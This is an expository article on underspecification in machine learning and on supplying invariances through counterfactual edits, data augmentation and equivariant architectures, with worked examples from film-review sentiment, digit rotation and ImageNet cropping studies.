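# Telling a model what should not matter: counterfactual edits, data augmentation and equivariant architectures

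## Why labels leave open what a model should ignore

In supervised machine learning, a program adjusts a model until the model reproduces the correct outputs, or labels, for a set of example inputs. A label gives the right answer for one input but doesn't show which parts of the input determine that answer and which should not affect it. Researchers supply this missing information by writing pairs of examples that differ by one small edit, using a program to transform the training data, or building a network whose equations prevent its output from depending on a given change.

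Suppose a model reads film reviews and predicts whether the reviewer liked the film. Its training set has four reviews, and two rules could explain them. Under the opinion rule, a review is positive if it contains praise. Under the genre rule, a review is negative if it contains the word "horror" and positive otherwise.

| Review | Label | Opinion rule | Genre rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dull horror film | negative | negative | negative |
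| A clumsy horror film | negative | negative | negative |
| A superb romantic film | positive | positive | positive |
| A charming romantic film | positive | positive | positive |
| A superb horror film (new) | none yet | positive | negative |

Both rules fit every label, but they disagree on the fifth review. Any English speaker knows which rule is right, but the table doesn't contain that knowledge. Real data have the same problem. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) trained simple classifiers on IMDb film reviews and found that "horror" was among the words that counted most towards a negative prediction.

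### More labels from the same source

Collecting more reviews may not solve this problem. If the source contains only bad reviews of horror films, another ten thousand of them will fit both rules just as the first four did. A realistic source will contain some praised horror films, and the pure genre rule will fail on those. But a mixed rule, which uses the opinion words when they are strong and the genre otherwise, may still do very well on that source.

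D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. The procedure selects only on that performance, so which of these models it returns is arbitrary.

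They separate this from a different failure, in which the wrong rule scores better on data from the source. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink carried information about the diagnosis, and a model that ignored it would have scored worse on held-out images. In the four film reviews, the opinion rule scores exactly as well as the genre rule, so the labels give no reason to prefer either.

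In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with five infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with ten infectious days. More early case counts make the estimate of the growth rate more precise but don't help distinguish the two pairs, which imply different epidemics later on. In the simulation, two settings that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

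To look for the same thing in neural networks, they retrained models while changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details of a run. If the source itself made a defect unavoidable, every run should show it to a similar degree. Fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on photographs from the ImageNet benchmark, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened copies, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so training had determined some properties of the models fairly well and others hardly at all.

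The variation among language models was easier to interpret. The team trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All the runs agreed closely with human scores (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but they differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between those associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

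Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found the same effect as in the older ResNet-50 and BERT models when they fine-tuned 278 small transformers that differed only in their pretraining seed. They trained each one on a geometry task about cities, using only questions whose cities all lay in the Americas or all lay elsewhere. Accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the pretraining losses lay within a 5% band and the median model scored 89% on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning. The task is set in a synthetic world, chosen because its true map is known, so the size of the spread probably doesn't carry over to commercial systems. But the result shows that models with good held-out scores can behave very differently on other inputs.

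*Out-of-distribution data*, test data from a different source or process than the training data, can expose such differences after training. To prevent them, the developer has to add information that the labels lack. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) draws the same conclusion about underspecification in general, that reliable learning needs additional task-specific information.

### Hints

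The idea of giving a learner such information directly is much older. Yaser Abu-Mostafa introduced it in *Learning from hints in neural networks* (1990). His later review, *Hints* (1995), defines hints as properties of the target function that people know independently of the training examples. The target function is the correct mapping from inputs to outputs, which the model should approximate. *Machines That Learn from Hints* (1995), his article for general readers, gives the example of a program that learns to recognise trees from pictures. A tree is still a tree after someone shifts or rescales the picture. People find this too obvious to mention, but the program lacks this information unless someone provides it.

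*A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) formalizes a hint as a test that the target function passes and that one can apply to any candidate function. Equivalently, a hint is a set of functions that contains the target. A hint can reduce underspecification. If F* is the set of models that fit the labels equally well, and H is the set of functions that pass the hint, a learner given both the labels and the hint only has to choose from the overlap of F* and H. For the film reviews, the hint "swapping the genre word leaves the verdict unchanged" removes the genre rule and keeps the opinion rule, without any new labels.

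A true hint also cannot rule out the right answer. *How Hints Affect Learning* (Abu-Mostafa, 1994) contrasts this with regularization, which restricts a model to simpler functions in the hope of better generalization. Regularization may rule out the right answer, because nobody knows in advance that the answer is simple.

All of this depends on the hint being true. In an experiment on currency trading, Abu-Mostafa and his colleagues gave a forecasting network the symmetry hint that if a pattern in the price history predicts a rise of the dollar against the mark, the same pattern in the mark's own history should predict a rise of the mark. Profits rose in all four currency markets tested. A hint made of random information barely changed performance, and a deliberately false one made it deteriorate rapidly. The article gives no figures, so only the direction of these results is informative,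 but the two controls are appropriate. They suggest that the improvement came from the hint's content and that a false hint is worse than none.

### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

Most of the relevant hints describe what should happen to the output when the input changes. Take a microscope image x of a tissue sample, and let g stand for turning the image by 90 degrees. A classifier f that labels the image "tumour" or "no tumour" should give the same label before and after the turn. This property is called *invariance*, written f(gx) = f(x). If a different model draws the outline of the tumour, the outline should turn with the image. This is *equivariance*, written f(gx) = g′f(x), where g′ is the matching change of the output, here a 90-degree turn of the outline. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing. The currency hint is also an equivariance, since swapping the two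 currencies in the input should reverse the forecast.

Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a *transformation group*. Combining any two gives another rotation in the set, and each one has an inverse. Applying all four to an image produces its *orbit*, which here contains at most four pictures. An invariant classifier gives every picture in an orbit the same label, so the correct label for one picture determines the labels for the others.

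Film reviews fit this mathematics poorly. An editor who replaces "horror" with "romantic" can undo the change, but one who deletes a paragraph about the monster cannot restore it from the remaining text. No one can list every rewording that would leave the verdict unchanged, either. The equation f(gx) = f(x) still makes sense for any single change g, but these changes do not form a group, so there are no orbits to reason about.

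The review model needs to ignore *spurious cues*, features that predict the label in the training data but that the label does not depend on. In the table above, "horror" is a spurious cue, while "superb" is a *relevant feature* because the correct label depends on it. Both words predict the labels perfectly, so correlation alone cannot distinguish a spurious cue from a relevant feature. Kaushik and colleagues note that the standard tools of statistical learning do not provide this distinction. They borrow it from the study of causality, and it amounts to asking whether the label would still apply if someone changed the feature and nothing else.

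*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) makes this a formal condition on a model f. Let X(z) be the review as it would have read had the genre been z. The model should satisfy f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two genres z and z′. A dataset of real reviews has only one version of each review, so somebody has to write the other or find a substitute for it.

### Edits that flip the label and edits that keep it

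A *counterfactual pair* is an example and a minimally edited version of it, each with its correct label. There are two kinds of edit, and they give the learner different information.

Replacing "dull" with "superb" in "A dull horror film" changes the correct label from negative to positive. This is a *label-flipping edit*. Any rule that uses only the unedited words gives both versions the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The pair therefore shows that the unedited words, including "horror", are not enough to decide the label, and that the edited word matters.

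Changing the same review to "A dull romantic film" leaves the label negative. This *label-preserving edit* shows that the genre word is irrelevant, at least in that sentence. On its own, it doesn't show what is relevant. A model that gives every review the same answer would pass all such comparisons.

A word that is insufficient to change a model's label is not necessarily irrelevant to the model. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word and answers "positive" when the total is above zero. It gives "superb" +3, "dull" −3, "decent" +0.5, "horror" −1 and "romantic" 0. It labels both pairs correctly, with totals of −4 and +2 for the label-flipping pair and −4 and −3 for the label-preserving pair. Yet it still penalises horror films, and "A decent horror film" gets −0.5 and a wrong label. If training had also required equal totals for the label-preserving pair, "horror" and "romantic"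 would have had to have the same weight.

The same division of labour appears in recent work on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. Reward models tend to pick up length and formatting as spurious cues. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to improve or worsen one real quality, such as factual accuracy. They then trained the reward model to prefer the better version. To teach it what to ignore, they attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and trained the model to give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

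The method is attractive because nobody has to list the spurious cues beforehand. It raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, though that figure is for the whole method, not the ties alone. The ties only cover cases where both answers are useless, so the model still has to extrapolate that length should also not matter between two relevant answers.

### Evidence, pressure or a guarantee

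With edited pairs, a person (or a language model standing in for one) judges each case individually. Nobody needs a formula for what makes a review positive, so this method can handle sarcasm, negation and other changes that are hard to program. A training set that contains such pairs is called *counterfactually augmented data*. Like other labelled examples, the pairs are evidence against some rules, but the learner can still fit them in an unintended way.

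*Data augmentation* replaces the case-by-case judgement with a program. The developer supplies a transformation, such as rotating an image, and a rule for the label, which usually stays the same. The program can produce as many copies as there is compute to train on. The developer can also add a *consistency loss*, a penalty on differences between the model's outputs for an input and for its transformed copy. Abu-Mostafa used the squared difference of the two outputs and minimised a weighted sum of this error and the ordinary error on the labels. The penalty encourages consistency but doesn't guarantee it, because training can accept some inconsistency in exchange for a better fit to the labels, and it measures inconsistency only on the pairs that the program happened to draw.

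An *equivariant architecture* requires the most exact statement of what should not matter. The developer has to specify a transformation group, how it acts on the input, and how the output should respond, then find equations that satisfy these requirements for every setting of the weights. A crude way to get invariance to shifts is to centre the object in each image before the image enters the network. Two shifted copies then become the same input and get the same output, provided the whole object stayed in the frame. Group convolution gets a comparable result inside the network, layer by layer.

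Building an invariance into the architecture guarantees it. Abu-Mostafa already preferred direct implementation where feasible, writing that "the full benefit of the hint is realized", and meant his penalties for cases where it isn't feasible. Genre in film reviews seems to be one of those cases, because nobody can write down the group of transformations that change it.

The guarantee covers exactly the stated transformations, but it is much less clear how far evidence and pressure extend. Suppose a developer who wants a model to ignore genre adds thousands of pairs that swap "horror" and "romantic", and the trained model treats the two words identically. The model may have learned to ignore genre, or it may have learned only that these two words count the same, while "western", "slasher" and a remark about fake blood still affect its verdict. Both possibilities fit every pair, so more pairs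 of the same sort will not distinguish them, just as more early case counts did not distinguish the two epidemics.

Abu-Mostafa suggested that a tree recogniser could learn to ignore position from shifted pictures of faces or chairs, because this training requires only consistent outputs, not correct ones. That works if a network that becomes consistent about chairs also becomes consistent about trees. Experiments have to settle whether training on some instances of a change makes a network ignore the whole class of changes or only the instances in the training set.

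## Deciding which changes should not matter, and what a wrong choice costs

Someone has to decide which changes to the input should leave the output the same before writing an edited pair, an augmentation program or an equivariant architecture. This decision is easy to get slightly wrong. Tilting a page a little doesn't turn one digit into another, but turning it upside down can, so a model that treats both changes as irrelevant must make mistakes.

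### Writing the invariance down

A usable statement of an invariance specifies the change, its range and its exceptions. The developer then checks on actual examples that the change does not alter the correct label.

A classifier of single printed digits that is invariant to every rotation cannot distinguish 6 from 9, because a half turn makes each into the other. Suppose that all ten digits are equally common and that every 9 in the data is exactly some 6 turned by 180 degrees. The classifier must give a 6 and its upside-down copy the same label. The label "6" is wrong for the 9, "9" is wrong for the 6, and any other label is wrong for both. The classifier therefore mislabels at least half of the 6s and 9s, which make up 20% of the data, so its error rate is at least 10% however well it is trained.

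Within 15 degrees of upright, a tilted 6 doesn't look like a tilted 9, so ignoring these tilts doesn't force a classifier to make errors.

The range has to be part of the statement, though. Rotations of up to 15 degrees don't form a group, since twelve 15-degree turns in a row make a half turn. If f(gx) = f(x) held for a 15-degree turn g and every image x, including images that are already tilted, then f would also have to ignore half turns. The developer only wants an upright digit and its slightly tilted copies to get the same label. An augmentation program can apply that weaker requirement directly, and some methods learn the range from the data, but an architecture needs a relaxed form of equivariance.

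Exceptions are harder to foresee in film reviews. Swapping the genre word can change the sentiment, because "terrifying" is praise in "a terrifying horror film" and a complaint in "a terrifying children's film". A program that made this swap and kept the old label would train the model on a wrong label. The most direct check is to ask people who haven't seen the originals to label the changed examples.

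This check matters even more if the developer hopes that augmentation will remove a spurious cue. If most dogs in a training set appear in bright photographs and most cats in dark ones, changing the brightness at random breaks the association, much as an experimenter would by randomizing the lighting. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) shows that augmentation can count as an intervention on the inputs when the true outcome function f satisfies f(gx) = f(x), where g is the change applied to input x. The theory takes that condition from prior knowledge, for instance that rotating a photograph doesn't turn a cat into a dog, so someone still has to establish it for each new change.

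### How much error a wrong symmetry forces

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the digit calculation to other groups and data. It classifies each combination of an input and a transformation. Equivariance is *correct* for a combination if the transformed input occurs in the data with the output that the symmetry requires, *incorrect* if that input occurs with a different output, and *extrinsic* if that input never occurs. Under half turns, a 0 is a correct case, a 6 is an incorrect one, and a 4 is extrinsic because an upside-down 4 isn't any of the ten digits.

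Since an invariant classifier has only one label for each orbit, its best choice is the one with the most probability there, and it gets everything else in the orbit wrong. Let P(O) be the probability that an input falls in orbit O, and P(O, y) the probability that it falls there and has the correct label y. Then, summing over all orbits,

error rate ≥ Σ [P(O) − max P(O, y)],

where the maximum is over the labels y. (For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) In the digit example, the orbits shared by 6 and 9 hold 20% of the probability and each label has half of it, which gives 10% again. If 6s made up 15% of the data and 9s only 5%, the bound would fall to 5%. More data cannot lower the bound, and a sufficiently flexible network can reach it.

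When the output is a number, the best single answer for an orbit is the mean of its correct values, and the unavoidable squared error is their variance. If an orbit contains two equally common inputs with correct values 2 and 6, an invariant model does best by answering 4, with a squared error of 4. For an equivariant model, we first undo the transformation on each correct output. If the resulting outputs agree, the symmetry adds no error. If they differ and the transformation preserves lengths, as rotations do, the unavoidable squared error is their variance. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends these results to calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

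Wang and colleagues tested the digit bound, which predicted at most 90% overall accuracy, with a network that was invariant to quarter turns and reflections. On printed digits the network reached 92.5%, against 96.6% for an unconstrained network. Nearly all the loss was on 6s and 9s, as expected, with accuracy dropping from 95% to 63% on 6s and from 96% to 76% on 9s. The network probably exceeded the bound because an upside-down 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts, while the calculation assumed they were identical.

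On handwritten digits, the largest drop was on 2s, from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a vertical flip can make a 2 look like a 5. Someone who considered only rotations when choosing the group would have listed 6 and 9 as exceptions and missed the confusion between 2 and 5.

A symmetry can do harm even when the bound is zero. In one of the team's simulations, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Its policy network was equivariant to mirror reflection, so it couldn't use position to distinguish left from right. The two sides of the workspace had different sets of grey shades, so no mirrored scene occurred in the data and no two examples contradicted each other. The network succeeded only 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for an ordinary one, because it first had to learn which shades belonged to which side. Checking that no transformed example has a conflicting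 label is therefore necessary, but it doesn't prove that the symmetry is harmless.

The bounds also require knowing how probability is spread over the inputs, which Wang and colleagues call their major limitation. This is easy to work out for ten digits, but for photographs or medical scans, a developer would usually have to estimate how often a transformed input occurs with a different label.

### When a slightly wrong symmetry still pays

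Real symmetries are often only approximate, and several papers from 2026 ask when it is still worth imposing one. A single exception is enough to cause some error. For squared error and symmetrically distributed inputs, *Statistical Symmetry Release for Equivariant Quantum Learning* (2026) uses the inequality

‖f* − Πf*‖ ≥ ½ ‖f* − T_g f*‖,

where f* is the best possible predictor, Πf* is the closest equivariant function to it, and T_g f* is f* after the transformation g. The norm is a root-mean-square difference. The inequality holds for every g in the group, so the worst-violated transformation alone sets a minimum error. In the orbit with values 2 and 6, swapping the inputs changes each value by 4, so the root-mean-square error is at least 2, which is exactly what the answer 4 gives.

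Imposing a symmetry also leaves the model less to estimate. *How far can symmetry help?* (2026) separates this benefit from the error a wrong symmetry introduces, for covariance estimates, which describe how measurements taken at different times vary together. The squared error of a symmetrised estimate is exactly the estimation error in the symmetric part plus a constant A, the squared size of the true asymmetry. Collecting more samples reduces the estimation error but does not change A. An estimate without the symmetry avoids A but adds the error of estimating the asymmetric part from the data. Imposing the symmetry therefore helps only while that added error is larger than A. If the added error were 10/n for n samples and A were 0.1, the symmetry would help below 100 samples and hurt above.

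*Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026) also finds that the tolerable asymmetry shrinks as the data improve. In its favourable case, with an exact fourfold symmetry and 60 samples, imposing the symmetry cut the off-diagonal squared error by 66%. These results concern averaging a covariance surface, and a deep network's error won't split so neatly. But the same trend should hold, so a symmetry that helped on a pilot dataset is worth retesting once the dataset has grown.

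Constraints can also help just by making a model simpler, so a gain from a constraint isn't necessarily due to the symmetry itself. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) controls for this with a wrong group whose orbits are the same size as the right group's and require the same amount of computation. The right group did better by 1.97 on the paper's exchange-rate scale (95% interval 0.79 to 3.26). The paper also describes the wrong group as worse than no constraint, based on its rate of −0.77. That claim is less secure, because the interval for this rate runs from −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero, and the right group's advantage over the wrong one doesn't show how the wrong one compares with no constraint.

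### When the unwanted factor has no group

These calculations don't apply to genre in film reviews, because genre has no orbits. We can still use counterfactual invariance, the condition f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, where Z is the unwanted factor, here genre. Ordinary data can't confirm this condition directly, but the condition implies a pattern we can look for in such data. The pattern depends on which variables cause which.

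| Direction of cause | Source of the link between Z and label Y | Implied condition |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | common cause or selection | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| Text causes label | common cause, no selection | f(X) independent of Z |
| Text causes label | selection, no common cause, purely spurious link | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

A star rating causes the text of a review, because the reviewer writes the review to explain an opinion they already have. Suppose 30% of horror reviews and 70% of romance reviews are positive. A perfect classifier will predict those same rates, so its predictions depend on genre overall. Among positive reviews alone, or negative reviews alone, its predictions don't depend on genre. Requiring equal rates overall would therefore force the classifier to make errors, but it already meets a requirement of equal rates within each rating.

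The causal direction is reversed for votes on whether a review is "helpful", because readers read the text before voting. Suppose people who buy books both write happier reviews and give more helpful votes. The kind of product is then a common cause of sentiment and votes. An invariant predictor can use only the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect, and under the paper's assumptions these parts are statistically independent of sentiment. Its predictions should therefore have the same distribution for happy and unhappy reviews. Comparing only reviews with equal votes would be a mistake here, because the text and the product type both influence the votes, so holding the votes fixed creates a statistical link between text and product type.

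The third row covers datasets that include an example only if it passes a filter related to both Z and Y. "Purely spurious" means that the parts of the text that Z affects add no information about the label once Z and the rest of the text are known.

Choosing the wrong row has measurable effects. The paper reports tests of BERT trained on Amazon clothing reviews, with a penalty on differences between the distributions of predictions for different values of Z, either overall or within each label. In one test, the label caused the text, and small alterations to "the" and "a" carried the spurious information. Switching these alterations changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews under the within-label penalty, which matches this causal structure, and for at least 2.8% under the overall penalty. Strong versions of the overall penalty also reduced accuracy on ordinary test reviews. In a test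 with natural reviews, where the label again caused the text, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped sentiment adjectives.

Even the matching condition is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, because it compares groups of reviews rather than two versions of the same review. Changing the genre could flip a model's predictions on half of all reviews, and the overall distributions would stay the same if equally many moved in each direction. Edited pairs avoid this problem because they contain both versions of each review. Independence in the data also doesn't prove that Z has no effect on the predictions. Some values of Z may never occur in training (a dataset without westerns can't be used to test how the model treats them), and an omitted common cause of Z and the text may hide an effect.

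A predictor that satisfies counterfactual invariance perfectly can also lose useful information. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. Detail then helps predict helpfulness, but a predictor that is invariant to sentiment can't use it, because sentiment affects how detailed a review is. The paper proves that the best invariant predictor may discard information that would have been useful in every setting considered. This loss doesn't occur when the link between sentiment and helpfulness is purely spurious. A developer who decides that sentiment should not matter therefore also has to decide whether its effects on other, useful features should matter.

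### Models that ignore too much

Neural networks can ignore relevant features without being told to. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer contains the class scores and many other values that the classifier doesn't use for its decision. They combined the class scores from one image with the other values from a second image, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but received exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A similar attack worked on a ResNet-152, so the unusual architecture wasn't the cause.

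The team attributes this to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Once a few features predict the label well, training with this loss does little to make the network use the others. In a simpler test, their network was 100% accurate at telling which of two spheres a point was on, where one sphere had ten times the radius of the other. They could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

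Deliberately adding an invariance can make a model worse. Much research on adversarial robustness tries to make classifiers ignore any change that alters each pixel by at most ε, but some of those changes also change the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for changes within such a limit that turn one handwritten digit into another. With ε = 0.4, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, they generated 100 examples with a program, and one of them drew another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits. The team counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label, which happened for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

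One of the classifiers they tested had a mathematical proof that its accuracy would stay at or above 87% under any change of this size. It gave the original label on 96% of the automatic examples, consistent with the proof. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade examples. The proof was correct, but it measured accuracy against the original label, even where the digit had changed.

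Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the images in this dataset are centred and cleaned up, so few or none of the digits lie so close to another class. An undefended network did better on the altered digits. It gave the new label for 51% of the automatically generated examples that had changed people's answers, against 8% for one of the robust models. Networks trained with a smaller ε did better, but even those trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

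No better choice of ε would fully solve this, because the same amount of pixel change can be meaningless noise in one place and a new stroke in another. A different measure of distance might help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always places same-class images closer than different-class images is as hard as solving the classification task, since developers with such a measure could classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. Stating the range of a change exactly can therefore require the knowledge that the model is supposed to learn.

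### A crop that helps on average

Random cropping is among the most common augmentations for photographs. It cuts out a random part of the image, enlarges it and keeps the label, which assumes that the part shows the same thing as the whole. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) varied the smallest permitted crop from 100% of the image down to 8% and trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each setting. Average accuracy rose as they allowed smaller crops, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

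For 2.6% of the 1,000 classes, a statistical test at 99% confidence rejected the hypothesis that cropping had improved accuracy; chance alone could explain about 1%. The same test rejected it for 0.7% of classes with a vision transformer and 0.0% with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so clear losses seem to depend on the architecture. Weight decay, which discourages large weights and encodes no invariance, also lowered accuracy on some classes, so a false assumption about crops can't explain all class-level harm.

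Balestriero then joined Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues in reexamining the result. *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (2023) found that ambiguous labels explain much of the loss. ImageNet gives each image one label, although many images show several objects or fit two nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When the group used newer annotations that accept every plausible label, the average drop for the 50 classes with the largest losses shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the labels explain, because the 50 classes were the worst under the *old* labels and would probably look less extreme under any other measure. A fairer comparison covers all classes. Of these, 83 lost more than 4 points under the old labels and 37 did under the new ones, so a real effect remains for some classes.

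Kirichenko and colleagues traced part of the remaining loss to crops that make one class look like another. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the model learns to label wheels as cars. Of the confusions they examined, 53% were between similar but distinct objects, such as frying pans and woks, and 10% were between unrelated ones, such as bath towels and pillows.

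Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning off cropping for the classes that suffered. When the later group replicated this, accuracy on the 50 affected classes fell from 53.9% to 43.0%, because the crops of cars still taught the model that wheels were cars. The group therefore weakened cropping for the 50 classes that attracted the most additional false predictions, which in this example means cars. Accuracy on the affected classes rose to 56.3%, and the overall average barely changed, from 76.8% to 76.7%. Weakening cropping for every class raised accuracy on the affected classes further, to 59.1%, but reduced the average to 74.7%. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) later reported a training method that reduced the accuracy gaps between classes on five datasets.

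## Collecting and training on human-edited pairs

People can rewrite a film review so that only its verdict changes, which no simple program can do. Kaushik and colleagues, whose classifiers had treated the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review, paid online workers to edit reviews until the opposite label was correct. They then trained models on the original and edited reviews together.

### The protocol

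The IMDb dataset has 25,000 training reviews. The team dropped the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. They recruited editors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. They used pilot rounds to set the pay and improve the instructions.

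Each editor saw a review and a target label, the opposite of the current one. The instructions were to make a small number of changes so that the target label fits the new text, to keep the text coherent, and to change nothing unnecessarily. These are three of the resulting edits, shortened:

| Original | Revision | New label |
|---|---|---|
| "one of the worst ever scenes", 3 stars out of 10 | "one of the wildest ever scenes", 8 stars out of 10 | positive |
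| the world of Atlantis "is fantastic" | the world of Atlantis "is supposed to be fantastic" | negative |
| "thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" | "thoroughly mind numbing 'thriller-drama'" | negative |

A list of opposites could have produced the first edit, but not the second, which keeps the positive word but changes the text around it so that it is no longer praise. In the third, the editor also put quotation marks around the genre to suggest sarcasm.

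Two workers revised each review. The team read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment had not changed or because the text was spam. For 60 reviews neither revision was acceptable, which left 2,440. The team randomly kept one revision of each and split the pairs into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. The reported reasons for rejection concern the label, so the team would probably have accepted a revision that changed the sentiment but also made unnecessary edits.

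Workers were paid $0.65 per revision, which took about five minutes in the pilots, or $7.80 an hour. Two revisions of each of the 2,500 reviews come to about $3,250, or roughly $1.33 per usable pair, not counting the researchers' four weeks of reading. The whole study cost more, $10,778, because it also included a second task.

That task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). Editors wrote four revisions of each of 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset for this task. For each of the other two labels, they changed the premise in one revision and the hypothesis in another. For example, the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entails the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool". One editor changed "cutting something with"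 to "reading something about", which changed the label to contradiction.

Checking was stricter here. Three other workers judged each revised pair for $0.15 a judgement, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They discarded about 9% of the data. Across both tasks, 713 people took part, and the final datasets contain edits by 518 of them.

### What the editors disagreed about

Two people had revised each review, so the team could measure how often both changed the same places, dividing the number of positions both editors had changed by the number at least one had changed. If each editor changes ten positions and four coincide, this gives 4/16, or 25%. The actual average was 25.5%. Overlap fell from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words or punctuation marks to 16.2% for the longest ones.

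Agreement between editors can be low even when their edits are valid, because there are many ways to reverse the verdict of a long review. A single pair shows that the edited words were enough to flip the label in that review, but many of the unedited words may also be relevant features that another editor would have changed.

The edited words seem to carry much of the information that transfers to other kinds of text. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, replaced parts of the original training reviews with random words and tested the resulting models on Yelp reviews of businesses. Replacing all the words editors changed lowered the accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that adds up word weights) by 28.7 percentage points. Replacing all the other words instead raised it by 1.5 points. BERT's accuracy fell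 by 31.4 and 13.6 points respectively, so BERT also learned something useful from the words editors left alone.

Anyone repeating the protocol could keep both revisions of each review, since the second is already paid for. They could also retrieve related sentences to show editors before editing begins. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) found in *CORE* that editors who saw retrieved text relied less on easy devices such as negation and antonyms.

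### How pooling cancels a cue

Suppose 100 of the original reviews contain the word "horror", 80 of them negative and 20 positive. The editors reverse the verdict of each review without changing the genre.

| Reviews containing "horror" | Negative | Positive | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Revisions | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In the pooled data, "horror" on its own no longer predicts the label. If n negative and p positive originals contain the word, each label ends up with n + p reviews containing it. The same holds for any word that nobody edits, including cues the researchers never thought of. Words such as "worst" still predict the label, because editors remove them when making a review positive and add similar words when making one negative.

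The cues cancel only if the originals and revisions are combined in equal numbers. In the revisions alone, "horror" is just as strong a cue as before, but for the opposite label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) counted word cues in another set of edited IMDb reviews, in which every edit flipped the label, and found no apparent difference between the edited texts and the originals. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, where edits to the median word changed the answer 43% of the time, nearly all the cues had disappeared. This fits their theory, which predicts that edited texts alone lose their single-word cues if the edits flip the label half the time. The theory relies on strong independence assumptions, which they call unrealistic for human edits.

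Kaushik and colleagues also tried an unequal mixture of 19,000 originals and the 1,707 revisions. If "horror" occurred at the rates in the table, about 75% of the reviews containing it in this mixture would still be negative. The SVM scored 87.3% on revised test reviews after training on equal halves, but only 76.2% after training on the unequal mixture, which contained six times as many reviews. BERT's score fell much less, from 95.1% to 93.9%.

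A model that has the word "superb" available might not seem to need "horror" at all. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues use a small linear model to explain why it uses both. Let x₁ be the relevant feature, x₂ the spurious cue, and z a common cause of the two:

x₁ = bz + noise, x₂ = cz + noise, y = ax₁ + noise.

A regression gives x₂ a weight of zero when x₁ is measured exactly. When x₁ is measured with error, x₂ gets some weight because it provides indirect information about x₁. That weight grows with the error, up to a fixed limit. The paper argues that real models are in a similar position because they learn an imperfect representation of sentiment from limited text. With a, b, c and all the variances set to 1, the weights are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. Editing x₁ independently of z corresponds to setting b to zero, which changes the weights to 0.5 and 0 even though the measurement error remains.

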